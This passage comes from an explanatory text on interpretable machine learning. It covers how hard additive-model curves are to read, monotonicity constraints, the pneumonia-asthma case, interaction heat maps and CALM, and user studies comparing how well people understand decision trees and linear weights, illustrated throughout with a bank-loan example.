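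The researchers wanted to predict how much mental effort reading a curve takes. They made 1,120 plots by fitting three types of additive model to 20 real datasets, then chose 144 that varied widely in appearance. They removed the feature names and standardised the axes. Of the 83 people recruited online, 57 got a perfect score on a short graph-reading test. These participants practised reading values from curves, then ranked plots by effort, chose the harder of two plots, and rated single plots on a scale from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9. At least 12 people rated each plot.

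| Property of the plot | Variation in average ratings explained | Choices between two plots predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinks | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| Number of stretches between changes of trend | 85.7% | 70.6% |
| Degree of polynomial needed to imitate the curve | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Average distance between kinks | 69.5% | 71.3% |
| Length of the curve | 69.4% | 78.3% |

The middle column uses the logarithm of each property, which fitted better than the property itself. Without the logarithm, the number of kinks explained 73.2% of the variation. The resulting formula is

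predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This gives 1.7 for a straight line, 2.7 for a U-shape, 3.9 for four kinks and 7.1 for fifty. The first kink adds almost a full point and the twelfth adds about 0.1.

The number of kinks did only slightly better than the number of stretches between changes of trend, a closely related count. It also predicted fewer choices than the length of the curve did, though mainly because 9% of the pairs had equal numbers of kinks, so the formula gave no answer for them. When the numbers differed, the formula was right about 83% of the time. The researchers fitted the formula to average ratings of these same 144 plots, so 86.4% is probably too high for new plots and certainly too high for one person's opinion.

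Finding a plot hard is also different from misreading it. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people made errors on the plots with higher predicted effort, but this wasn't their main test. Counting kinks also misses some complexity, because a staircase that only rises has no kinks, however many steps it has. And participants saw one unlabelled curve at a time. With labels, a loan officer might find a kink at age 65 easy to follow because people retire at about that age.

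In psychology experiments on function learning, participants see a value of one quantity, guess the value of another and are then told the right answer, over many trials. They generally learn rising straight lines fastest, falling lines more slowly, and U-shapes and other relations that change direction more slowly still. Many seem to assume at first that more of one thing means more of the other. They learn from examples without seeing a graph, much like a loan officer who learns how the model behaves from its decisions. Such an officer could easily miss that the oldest and youngest applicants are both at a disadvantage. The graph of the age curve would make this obvious, with only one kink to read.

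### Forcing a curve to go one way

A monotonicity constraint makes the fitting procedure consider only curves that never fall, or only curves that never rise. For a curve made of steps with heights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, a rising constraint means w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃ ≤ …

Constraints can make a model easier to accept. Suppose the bank's curve for the debt ratio dips between 31% and 33% because a few borrowers in that range happened to repay. The dip is probably noise, but the bank would have to tell some refused applicants that slightly more debt would have got them the loan, which would be hard to defend. If the curve is constrained never to dip, the bank can promise that more debt never helps an application, and a regulator doesn't have to check the curve for exceptions.

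Zhong and colleagues show how to add such a constraint after training. Their method first maps out a large set of additive models whose loss (prediction error plus penalties for complexity) is within a chosen margin of the best, here 1%. On a diabetes dataset, the curve for blood pressure mostly fell but jumped up at a pressure of about 60. Finding a model in the set whose curve only fell took 0.04 seconds. But when the researchers flattened the jump by hand in two particular ways, neither edited model was in the set, and the closest models in the set kept a small step.

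The same constraint does harm when the reversal is real. If the bank requires that predicted risk never fall with age, the best curve for its five age groups is 10.25% from age 20 to 60 and 20% at age 70. This curve gives the youngest borrowers half their true risk and 45-year-olds double theirs. The graph also looks simpler and more sensible than the true pattern, so a reader has no reason to doubt it.

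*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives a possible medical example. Chang, Tan and colleagues fitted an EBM to intensive-care records. The risk of death generally rose with systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, so patients just above one do better than patients just below it. Forcing the curve never to fall would have erased this sign of effective treatment. But in one simulation they replaced the real outcomes with ones from a smooth curve, and tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the fitting method.

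An expert who expects a monotonic effect should first fit the curve without forcing it to be monotonic and look at the result. If the curve goes against the expected direction where there are few cases, the constraint probably improves the model, but if it does so where there are thousands, the expert may have overlooked something.

### What the pneumonia model revealed

The case of the asthma patients began with a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

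A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This rule reflected the intensive care that asthmatic patients had received. The networks had surely learned the same pattern from the same records. The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but had no way to find out what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might advise sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients.

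Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model had 46 features and 10 interactions between pairs of features, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that nobody noticed the problem with chest pain in the 1990s because the rule-learning system produced no rule about it.

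Logistic regression had also exposed the asthma problem, as a negative weight. A curve shows no more than a weight does for a yes-or-no feature, but curves are more useful for measurements such as heart rate. The heart rate graph was high at both ends and showed no detail from 40 to 120, which looked odd enough that the researchers checked the data and found no patients in that range. Someone had recorded a heart rate of zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured. A single weight for heart rate would have hidden this.

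The researchers propose correcting how the model handles asthma by either deleting its graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both edits take seconds, but neither is fully satisfactory. Deleting the graph makes the model treat asthmatic patients like everyone else, although their risk would be much higher without hospital care. Redrawing it requires an expert to choose how much asthma raises the risk, because nearly all asthmatic patients in the records received that care. If the hospital instead removed asthma as a feature and retrained the model, overlapping features such as wheezing could take over some of its effect.

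Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under patients' usual care, but not for deciding on treatment. The asthma graph is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the model's purpose can tell whether the graph shows a mistake.

The approach is also limited by model size. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 features and a model with 4,456 terms. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, instead of presenting the whole model. A doctor can check one prediction this way, but a flaw like the one for asthma could go unnoticed in the thousands of graphs that nobody looks at.

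### Different curves from the same data

The hospital researchers questioned their model because they could see its curves, but another fitting method might have produced different curves. Chang and colleagues compared several methods on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, often used to study the COMPAS risk score. Three of the models predicted rearrest almost equally well. Race had almost no effect in one but a strong effect in another, which was made of splines. The spline model's predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, while a third model's curve for length of stay was flat.

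The training procedures explain much of this. The model with almost no effect of race was a variant of the EBM that always grows its next tree on whichever feature reduces the error most. Features that overlap with race then absorb most of its effect before the procedure selects race. A standard EBM cycles through every feature in turn, and its curve for race showed a much larger effect. The training procedure for the model with the flat curve penalizes every difference between neighbouring steps, so the curve rises or falls only where the data strongly support a change.

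As with weights, each graph shows how its own model calculates, which may not reflect what is true of the defendants. An auditor who saw only the first model could conclude that the records contain no racial pattern, and the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

A single dip in a model's curve can be hard to interpret. One feature in the intensive-care records measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Chang and colleagues saw the risk of death drop sharply at a value of 332 in two kinds of model. Doctors usually hadn't taken this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop therefore came from how the data had been prepared. The spline model couldn't bend sharply enough to follow it, and underestimated the risk for patients with values from 300 to 600.

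Zhong and colleagues also found a dip near 330 in these records. To test whether it was an accident of one model, they drew 10,000 models at random from their set of nearly equal ones. The risk jumped down at that point in 7,012 of them and jumped up in some of the others. Only 0.012% of patients fell in the affected range, or three people in a dataset the size of Chang and colleagues', so the risk there could take almost any value without making a model less accurate. Both explanations may be right if the nearly empty range lies next to the filled-in value. But a reader who saw only the curve couldn't tell whether the dip came from a group of healthy patients or from three unusual ones.

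For this reason, a graph should show how many cases lie under each part of the curve, as Caruana and colleagues recommend. They also add error bars from 100 rounds of resampling, which helped them dismiss a drop in pneumonia risk above age 100 as probably unreal. Every round uses the same fitting method, however, so the error bars can't show how the curve would differ under another method. To see that, the bank would have to fit two or three kinds of additive model and compare their curves.

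### When one effect depends on another

The curves of an additive model can't represent an interaction, however they are fitted. Among the bank's 100 past loans, borrowers with under four years in the job defaulted 20% of the time if their debts were low and 88% of the time if their debts were high. For borrowers with longer tenure, the rates were 3% and 13%. High debts therefore go with an increase of 68 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The gap is smaller on the log-odds scale but still large, since high debts multiply the odds of default by about 29 in the first group and 5 in the second. An additive model has to use one debt curve for both groups, so it overstates the effect of debt for some people and understates it for others.

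If the bank adds the interaction to the model, the predictions improve, but, as with the bank's tree, nobody can describe the effect of debt without mentioning years in the job. If the effect of years in the job also depends on the type of employment, the description has to include that too.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how complex an interaction people can follow. According to the University of Queensland's news release about the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), 30 academics had to complete partial descriptions of interactions that were shown with bar graphs of the same interactions. For the bank, a description of a three-way interaction might be: "High debts raise the risk more for new employees than for long-serving ones, and this difference is larger for seasonal workers than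 for salaried ones." To check this description, a reader has to consider all three features together.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that people can handle a relation among at most four variables. This limit resembles Cowan's limit of about four chunks, but the graphs stayed in view, so participants had more difficulty relating the variables to each other than remembering them. The participants were academics, so the practical limit for most bank staff may well be lower.

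The limit applies when a person wants to understand how the answers to a model's questions depend on each other, for example to judge whether the bank's policy on debt makes sense. It doesn't apply to someone following a single path through a decision tree, who can answer ten questions one after another.

### Heat maps for pairs of features

The most common compromise is to allow interactions between two features only:

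g(expected outcome) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution to the score. Caruana and colleagues first fitted the single-feature curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well each explained the remaining errors, and kept ten. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The researchers suggest this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

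Readers can manage one heat map, but a feature that appears in several is harder to follow. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, in which the hour of the day has its own curve and also appears in seven heat maps. To find out how rentals change between 8 and 10 in the morning, a reader has to look up two values in each of the eight graphs, and needs the values of seven other features to find the right places in the heat maps.

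There is also more than one way to divide the same model between curves and heat maps. Suppose that the bank adds 4 points for applicants with both high debts and a short time in the job, and nothing for anyone else. It could put all 4 points in the heat map and leave the curves for debt and tenure flat, so that neither feature seems to matter by itself. Or it could use this version:

| | Constant | Debt | Tenure | Heat map | Total |
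|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts, short tenure | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| High debts, long tenure | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Low debts, short tenure | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Low debts, long tenure | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The totals are the same, but high debts now add 2 points compared with low debts, not counting the heat map. To settle on one version, statisticians use functional ANOVA, which requires each curve to average zero and each heat map to average zero along every row and every column. Any part of an effect that a curve can represent must then go into the curve instead of the heat map. If the four groups in the table are equally large, the table shows the only version that meets these requirements.

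This makes the curve for debt the average effect of debt across applicants, so it depends on who the applicants are. If 90% of them had a long tenure, whatever their debts, the difference between high and low debts would shrink from 2 points to 0.4, although each applicant's score would stay the same. When features are correlated, the bank must also decide whether to average over the combinations that occur in its data or over all combinations equally. No averaging rule can determine how much of one applicant's score is due to debt, because the point in the heat map comes from debt and tenure jointly.

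### Curves that depend on a condition

Cancer is a yes-or-no feature, so the heat map for age and cancer could equally be drawn as a graph with two curves for age, one for patients with cancer and one for those without. The conditionally additive local model (CALM) in the 2026 paper with the bicycle example is based on this idea. Each feature has one graph, which may contain several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which curve applies. The graph for the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 in the morning, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the day-off curve subtracts 122.

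To find the conditions, the computer trains an accurate black box and measures how much each feature's effect varies from case to case. Where the effect varies a lot, the computer builds a small decision tree from the other features, choosing splits that make the effect as uniform as possible within each branch. Many of these trees are redundant. For example, if the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, the effect of the type of day also depends on the hour. The computer therefore keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an imitation of the black box. It then fits one curve per branch to the original data, and the finished model makes its predictions without the black box.

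Because of these conditions, a feature's graph can leave out part of that feature's effect. If the bank has one debt curve for people with under four years in the job and another for everyone else, reaching four years changes the contribution of debt as well as that of tenure. The graph for tenure doesn't include the change in debt's contribution. CALM marks such places with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the hidden jump. In the bicycle model, the curves for temperature and year switch between 6 and 7 a.m., so anyone comparing rentals at 5 and 8 a.m. has to add between 36 and 334 to the difference shown by the hour's curve.

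Between 8 and 10 there is no dotted line, and CALM gives a single change for each type of day, 353 fewer rentals on working days and 134 more on days off. In the model with heat maps, the change ranges from 430 fewer to 257 fewer on most working days, depending on the other features. The researchers consider the single number an advantage, and it describes CALM's calculation exactly. But the model with heat maps predicted rentals more accurately, so some of the variation that CALM leaves out is probably real.

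More conditions capture more of that variation but make the graphs harder to read. With one, two and three levels of conditions, the graph for the hour had two, four and eight curves. The researchers consider two curves readable at a glance and eight too many. With four curves, the default, the graph has three dotted lines, and at two of them the hidden jump can go in either direction. Across 24 datasets, the default added about eight curves in total to an ordinary additive model, while the comparable model with heat maps added about fifteen surfaces.

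The conditions were fairly stable. When the researchers trained CALM five times on overlapping parts of each dataset, 71% of the features had the same conditions every time. The 71% includes features that had no conditions in any model, so agreement was probably lower among features that did have conditions.

In an online study, 25 people answered two multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects rentals, once with CALM's curves and once with a main curve and heat maps. They were right 54% of the time with CALM and 34% with the heat maps. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%, so unfamiliarity with heat maps doesn't seem to explain the gap. However, everyone used CALM first, after five practice questions on a simpler CALM model, and had no similar practice with heat maps. One question asked how long it takes for the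 passing hours to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. Only 40% answered it correctly with CALM, and 12% with the heat maps.

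## Testing whether people can follow a model

CALM may have done better than the heat maps partly because of unequal practice. Details like this can change which model does better in a test, so a bank that wants to know whether its loan officers will follow a tree better than a formula has to plan the comparison carefully.

### Designing a fair comparison

The bank should choose the test based on what the officers will do with the model. If they mainly have to predict its decisions, the test should use forward simulation, and if they advise refused applicants, it should use counterfactual simulation. Officers would probably do better with the tree on the first task and with the formula on the second, so an average over both would hide the difference.

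The people who take the test should resemble the people who will use the model. Members of the public are cheap to recruit online, but unlike loan officers they don't know what a normal debt ratio looks like. Knowing the subject can also distort a test, because an officer who expects the bank to refuse anyone with heavy debts will predict many refusals correctly without reading the model. Researchers therefore often invent a subject that nobody knows, like the alien medicines in the experiments on decision sets, or label the features with letters. This shows how well people read the model, but it prevents them from using what they know to spot mistakes, so a test of error detection needs real features.

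The two forms should also make the same predictions. The bank's formula refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 60% and five years in the job, but its tree approves them. Officers who would refuse that applicant anyway would seem to understand the formula better than the tree. The bank can avoid this by testing officers only on applicants for whom the two forms agree, or by writing one policy in two forms, such as a tree and a table.

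A score means little unless the bank knows what people would have scored without seeing the model. If the model approves 80% of the applicants in the test, someone who always answers "approve" will be right 80% of the time. Using equal numbers of approvals and refusals lowers this to 50%. People can also learn to predict a model's decisions from examples, so another group should see the applicants and some past decisions but no formula or tree. In the apartment-price experiments, a comparison of this kind showed that people who saw eight weights predicted the model worse than people who saw none.

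The bank should record time as well as accuracy, since careful people may slow down on a harder model instead of making more mistakes. It should also test officers both with the model in view and after taking it away, because they won't always have it in front of them.

Small tests can easily miss real differences. Suppose people predict 77% of decisions correctly with one model and 64% with another. If each person answers one question, the bank needs about 190 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figures are 70% and 65%, it needs about 1,400. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each participant make 20 test predictions and calculated that groups of 50 would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop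 of 8.6 percentage points.

### Three models worked by hand

The experiment in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* followed part of this plan. The researchers paid 1,000 people recruited online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units per layer, in random order. They analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition right and said they had really tried. The data were artificial, with two to five features labelled with letters, and simple enough for all three kinds of model to classify perfectly.

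People saw the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet to multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. For the network, they filled in similar worksheets, one page per layer. Once people had worked out the output for one input, the researchers changed a feature and asked for the new output. This time the worksheets had no blanks to fill in, but people could still see their earlier calculations. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing at random and repeating the first answer would each be right half the time.

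| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with the tree than with the other two models on both tasks. On the first input, the difference between the logistic regression and the network was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because their worksheets were so alike. On changed inputs, people did significantly better with the logistic regression than with the network, and those using the network did no better than guessing.

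People can reuse their earlier work with a linear model. If a feature with a weight of 0.2 falls by 4, the total falls by 0.8 and the rest of the sum stays the same. In the network, the same change passes through several units, each of which outputs zero when its total is negative. In one question, feature a went from −85 to −89. The three units in the second layer had totals of about −1, −221 and −85, so they all output zero. The change could only lower these totals or leave them unchanged, so the answer had to stay the same. Someone who understood how the units worked and noticed the zeros could have answered in seconds.

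The logistic regression might have done better with a shorter worksheet. In the last step, people had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), for which the researchers suggested using a search engine, and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so people could have just checked the total's sign. Some of the 338 wrong answers may have come from this unnecessary calculation. The figures in the table therefore partly reflect these particular displays, and a better worksheet could narrow the tree's lead.

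### Counting operations

To predict how hard a model is to follow, the researchers also counted the operations that a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. For each question in a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. The leaf adds two more operations, so a path with q questions takes 3q + 2 operations, or 17 for five questions and 32 for ten.

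People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy also clearly fell for trees, but the researchers found no clear trend for the other two models. Each of those two models covered a fairly narrow range of operation counts, and the ranges didn't overlap, so any difference between the two could come from the number of operations or from the kind of model. The same problem weakens the researchers' suggestion that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations, because only the networks needed that many.

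Counting operations gives easy and hard steps the same weight. Checking whether 40 is above 35 is one comparison and working out −218 × 0.2 is one multiplication, but few people would find them equally easy. One of the logistic regression worksheets included a feature with a weight of zero, which requires a multiplication by the computer but almost no effort from the reader. The count also doesn't account for work that people can reuse. For a logistic regression, it was the same on the original and changed inputs, although people spent much less time on the changed one.

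A bank could reasonably use the count to compare two trees, or two versions of a formula. The count does not reliably show whether a tree is easier to follow than a formula, and it measures only the effort of working out one output, not of understanding the whole model.

### Weights and rules, in view and from memory

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that neither decision trees nor linear models were better overall at helping people predict a neural network's output. They recruited 340 people online to predict how a black-box network would sort either wines or mushrooms into two types. One group saw the weights of a linear model that imitated the network, another saw a decision tree that imitated it, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. The researchers called the categories "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could rely on what they knew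 about poisonous mushrooms.

Each person made 40 predictions, some with the weights or tree in view and some without, and saw the network's answer after each one. They were then given 40 more cases and asked to flip the network's output by changing one feature as little as possible, but they got no feedback on these.

On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% on the mushroom data and from 74.8% to 63.9% on the wine data. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset, and people working from memory on the wine data did better with weights (72.3%) than with a tree (63.9%). The researchers point out that the mushroom data have more nonlinear relations, which a tree can capture but a single set of weights can't.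 The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, with two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

People have to remember more details to follow a tree than to follow a set of weights. A tree of depth 3 has up to seven questions, each with a feature, a cutoff and two branches, and a reader who makes a mistake near the top ends up in the wrong part of the tree. One student in an earlier round of interviews compared a value with 0.56 when the right cutoff was 0.72. With weights, people often need to remember only which features raise the score and which lower it.

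However, hiding the weights may have done no harm because people weren't using them much. Everyone got feedback on all 40 predictions, so people may have learned to predict the network's output from the feedback alone. This seems especially plausible for the mushrooms, where people looking at the weights did barely better than people trying to remember a tree. A group with feedback and no explanation would have shown whether feedback was enough, but every group saw some kind of explanation.

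The researchers tested trees of depth 2 and 3, and linear models with three and six weights. Size had no significant effect on accuracy in either task, so they combined the two sizes in their comparisons, and the percentages above cover both. The result is weak evidence about larger models, because even six weights or a depth of 3 is small. People who look only at the two or three strongest features will also hardly notice the others.

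In the counterfactual task on the wine data, people given weights flipped the network's output 43.6% of the time and people given trees 26.8%. On the mushroom data, the groups didn't differ significantly. These scores are far below those for prediction, and the researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder because people have to reason backwards. That is probably true, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no predictions right, but changing a feature at random flips the output only if the feature, the direction and the size of the change all happen to be right.

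The tree's low score on the wine data is also partly due to how the researchers marked the answers. They asked people to change the feature just enough to flip the answer, but judged success by the output of the network, which the tree only imitated. Someone who moved a wine's alcohol content just past the tree's cutoff followed the instructions, but the network might switch at a different value. When the researchers simulated a reader using this method on the wine data with the tree in view, it flipped the tree's answer 61% of the time and the network's only 33%. This problem wouldn't arise if a bank, for example, used the tree itself to make decisions.

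### The shortcuts people take

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud while they worked with the weights and trees. Some students with weights roughly estimated the sum, ignoring small terms and trying only to work out whether the total was positive or negative. This became difficult when the total was close to zero. Others hardly used the numbers. They remembered the sign of each weight, looked at a bar that showed whether the feature's value was high or low, and judged which side had more in its favour. Students with a tree followed the path from the top.

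A few students calculated how to flip an output. One needed to lower the score by 290, saw that height had a weight of 90, and worked out that height had to fall by just over three. Others picked the feature they thought mattered most and changed it until the answer felt right.

With a tree, students usually changed the feature in either the top question or the last question on the path. Changing the feature in the last question tends to work because the neighbouring leaf usually has the opposite answer. A change at the top sends the case into a different branch, which may end in the same answer. Some students repeated a change from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one.

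To estimate how well each method worked, the researchers wrote a computer simulation of a reader who forgets things, makes occasional random errors and trades accuracy against time. The simulated reader took one second to read a number and two seconds to do a mental calculation, which is more realistic than counting each as one operation. After the researchers fitted the simulation to each participant's answers, it predicted the network with an average accuracy within about two percentage points of the participants'.

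In the simulation, judging by signs and bars gave the right prediction 73% of the time on the wine data, while rough sums did no better than guessing. On the mushroom data, rough sums were right 63% of the time, and signs and bars 53%. The researchers attribute the difference to the wine data's larger numbers, which make mental sums harder. The simulation also suggests that when people with trees tried to flip an output, about 43% of their attempts repeated an earlier change, which was the least accurate method.

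All these figures depend on the simulation, because nobody observed which methods the 340 participants used. If the figures are roughly right, the same weights can be useful or useless depending on how people read them. The researchers suggest teaching people the method that works best for the data, which would be much cheaper for a bank than replacing the model.

### Why the two experiments disagree

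When people could see the model, they scored 79% on the mushroom data with the tree and 66% with the weights, almost the same as the 77% and 64% in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. The results differ for the wine data, memory and changes to the input.

Every model in the worksheet experiment fitted the artificial data perfectly, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when one form suits the data better than another. The wine data are closer to linear, and a small tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with a few steps. Participants in the worksheet experiment also kept the model throughout, so it didn't test the task on which trees did worst.

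People also used the linear models differently. On the worksheets, they had to do every multiplication, once per model, with no chance to improve. The wine and mushroom groups could estimate from the bars, and had 40 rounds of feedback to get better at it. These groups may also have been better readers on average, because the researchers had turned away another 300 people who failed the screening questions.

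Finally, the "changed input" tasks differed. In the worksheet experiment, the researchers made the change and people only had to give the new output, which was about as easy as predicting the first one. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had people find the change themselves. A loan officer does the easier task when an applicant reports paying off a credit card, and the harder one when a refused applicant asks what to do to get approved.

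Older studies are just as divided. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite some in which people predicted better with rules, others in which they did better with weights, and one that found no clear advantage for either in counterfactual tasks. The tree is probably the better choice for the bank's officers if they will have it on screen and mostly need to anticipate decisions. If they work from memory or advise applicants, and the bank's policy is close to linear, the formula looks like the better choice.

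### When people only give their opinion

Asking people which model they find easiest to understand is much easier than testing them. Herm and colleagues asked about 200 people, recruited online as medical students. Half saw models that diagnosed heart disease from 13 features, and the other half saw models that detected tumours in brain scans. Participants rated how well each model explained its predictions, from 1 to 7. The table compares their median ratings with the ranking usually assumed in charts of model types, in which 1 is the most explainable.

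| Model | Assumed rank | Rating, heart disease | Rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Random forest | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The ratings form three distinct groups, with the tree-based models at the top, the two models that use weights in the middle and the network at the bottom. Linear regression, supposedly the easiest to explain, was rated well below the tree for heart disease.

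The ratings reflect how the explanations looked more than whether anyone could use them. Each random forest contained 100 trees, but the students didn't see them all, so they weren't rating how hard it is to follow a whole forest. The network came with no explanation. Each brain scan had about 50,000 pixels, and a tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels is nearly useless to a doctor, yet it still shared the highest rating. Herm and colleagues assume that perceived and actual understanding go together, but acknowledge that they didn't measure this directly.

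Opinions also depend on who gives them. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with formulas that predict loan defaults and fraud by multiplying features together, each raised to its own power. They rewrote each formula in three simpler forms: a sentence listing which features had to be high or low, a scorecard with points, and a tally that gave every condition one point. They asked 36 people to rate the forms and choose one for practical use. They compared the answers by profession, using 14 people who worked in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers.

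Both groups found the simpler forms easier than the formula. But the finance staff chose the sentence in 57% of cases and one of the two point systems in 29%, while the AI researchers chose a point system in 72% of cases and the sentence in 18%. The groups were small, so the exact figures might differ in a larger study, but a bank that lets its AI researchers choose the format for its risk department could easily end up with the wrong one.

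The staff's own choice would not be safe either. Lumadjeng and colleagues included a comprehension question, and between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct for every form. But the question was only about how a given feature affected the prediction, which people can tell from the direction of the effect. The sentence for loans lists seven conditions, such as a low last payment, but doesn't state how low the payment must be or what happens if only five of the conditions hold. Someone could answer the comprehension question perfectly and still be unable to predict the decision for an ordinary applicant. The scorecard states the points and the threshold, but it also leaves out the cutoffs for "high" and "low".

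### Right predictions from the wrong rule

Forward simulation avoids the problems of asking people for their opinions, but people can predict a model's output without knowing its rule. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay marked the stretch that mattered, accurately for one group and less accurately for three others. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

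In the group with accurate overlays, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. Someone who guesses has only about a 0.6% chance of doing so well, so luck can't explain this result. Of those 23 people, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern or mentioned only the overlay.

Some of them may have known more than they could put into words, because the shape of an abstract line is hard to describe. Debt ratio and years in a job are easier to describe, so the gap between what people know and what they can say might be smaller for loans. But a loan officer could also have learned a false rule that usually gives the right answer. Suppose the officer thinks the bank refuses young applicants with high debts, when in fact it refuses those with little time in the job. If the two rules give the same answer for nine applicants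 in ten, the officer will predict 90% of the decisions correctly but give some of the refused applicants the wrong reason. To detect this, the bank should test officers on applicants for whom the rules give different answers, such as a 50-year-old who has just changed jobs, and ask the officers to state the rule.

People who can state the rule don't always predict well either. In the group whose overlays were 85% accurate, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them got at least 16 predictions right. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter helps less when the overlay is partly in the wrong place.

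Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the two groups with the least accurate overlays, participants' accuracy averaged 54% and 53%, close to guessing, but 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings of understanding were moderately related to participants' accuracy when the overlays were fully accurate, but hardly related to it in the other groups.

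### Reading more than the model shows

People can also read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw accurate explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree that estimated the risk of a disease. For each explanation, they marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two could be judged from the explanation.

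One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was overall. For the logistic regression, the length of a bar was based on the absolute value of the weight, so the chart didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. One of the statements was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk, and the right answer was "cannot infer". Another explanation was a map of how the prediction changed with two features while the others stayed fixed. The researchers had picked the two features at random from those the model used, but readers could easily assume they were the most influential.

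| Explanation | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| A change that would flip the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself (weights or tree) | 50% |

When the explanations didn't give enough information to judge a statement, people did best with the change that would flip the prediction, but even then only 39% realised that they couldn't infer the answer. Guessing at random among the three options would be right a third of the time.

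Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are also the easiest to misread, but their evidence is mixed. People over-read the map and the bar chart more often than the flipped prediction, but not significantly more often than the weights or the tree, which they found hard. Some may also have answered from general knowledge, since most people have heard that a high body mass index is bad for health. It seems safer to conclude that people over-read all four explanations.

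More worryingly, people who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly on statements that an explanation left open, although they were less confident on statements it settled. A manager who trusts the most confident officer would therefore often be trusting one who had misread the model.

The bank can test for this by including questions that officers can't answer from its model. For example, it could ask whether time in the job usually affects the score more than debt does, which officers can't tell from the weights alone. An officer who confidently answers "yes" could still predict every decision correctly.

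## Measuring simplicity by calculation

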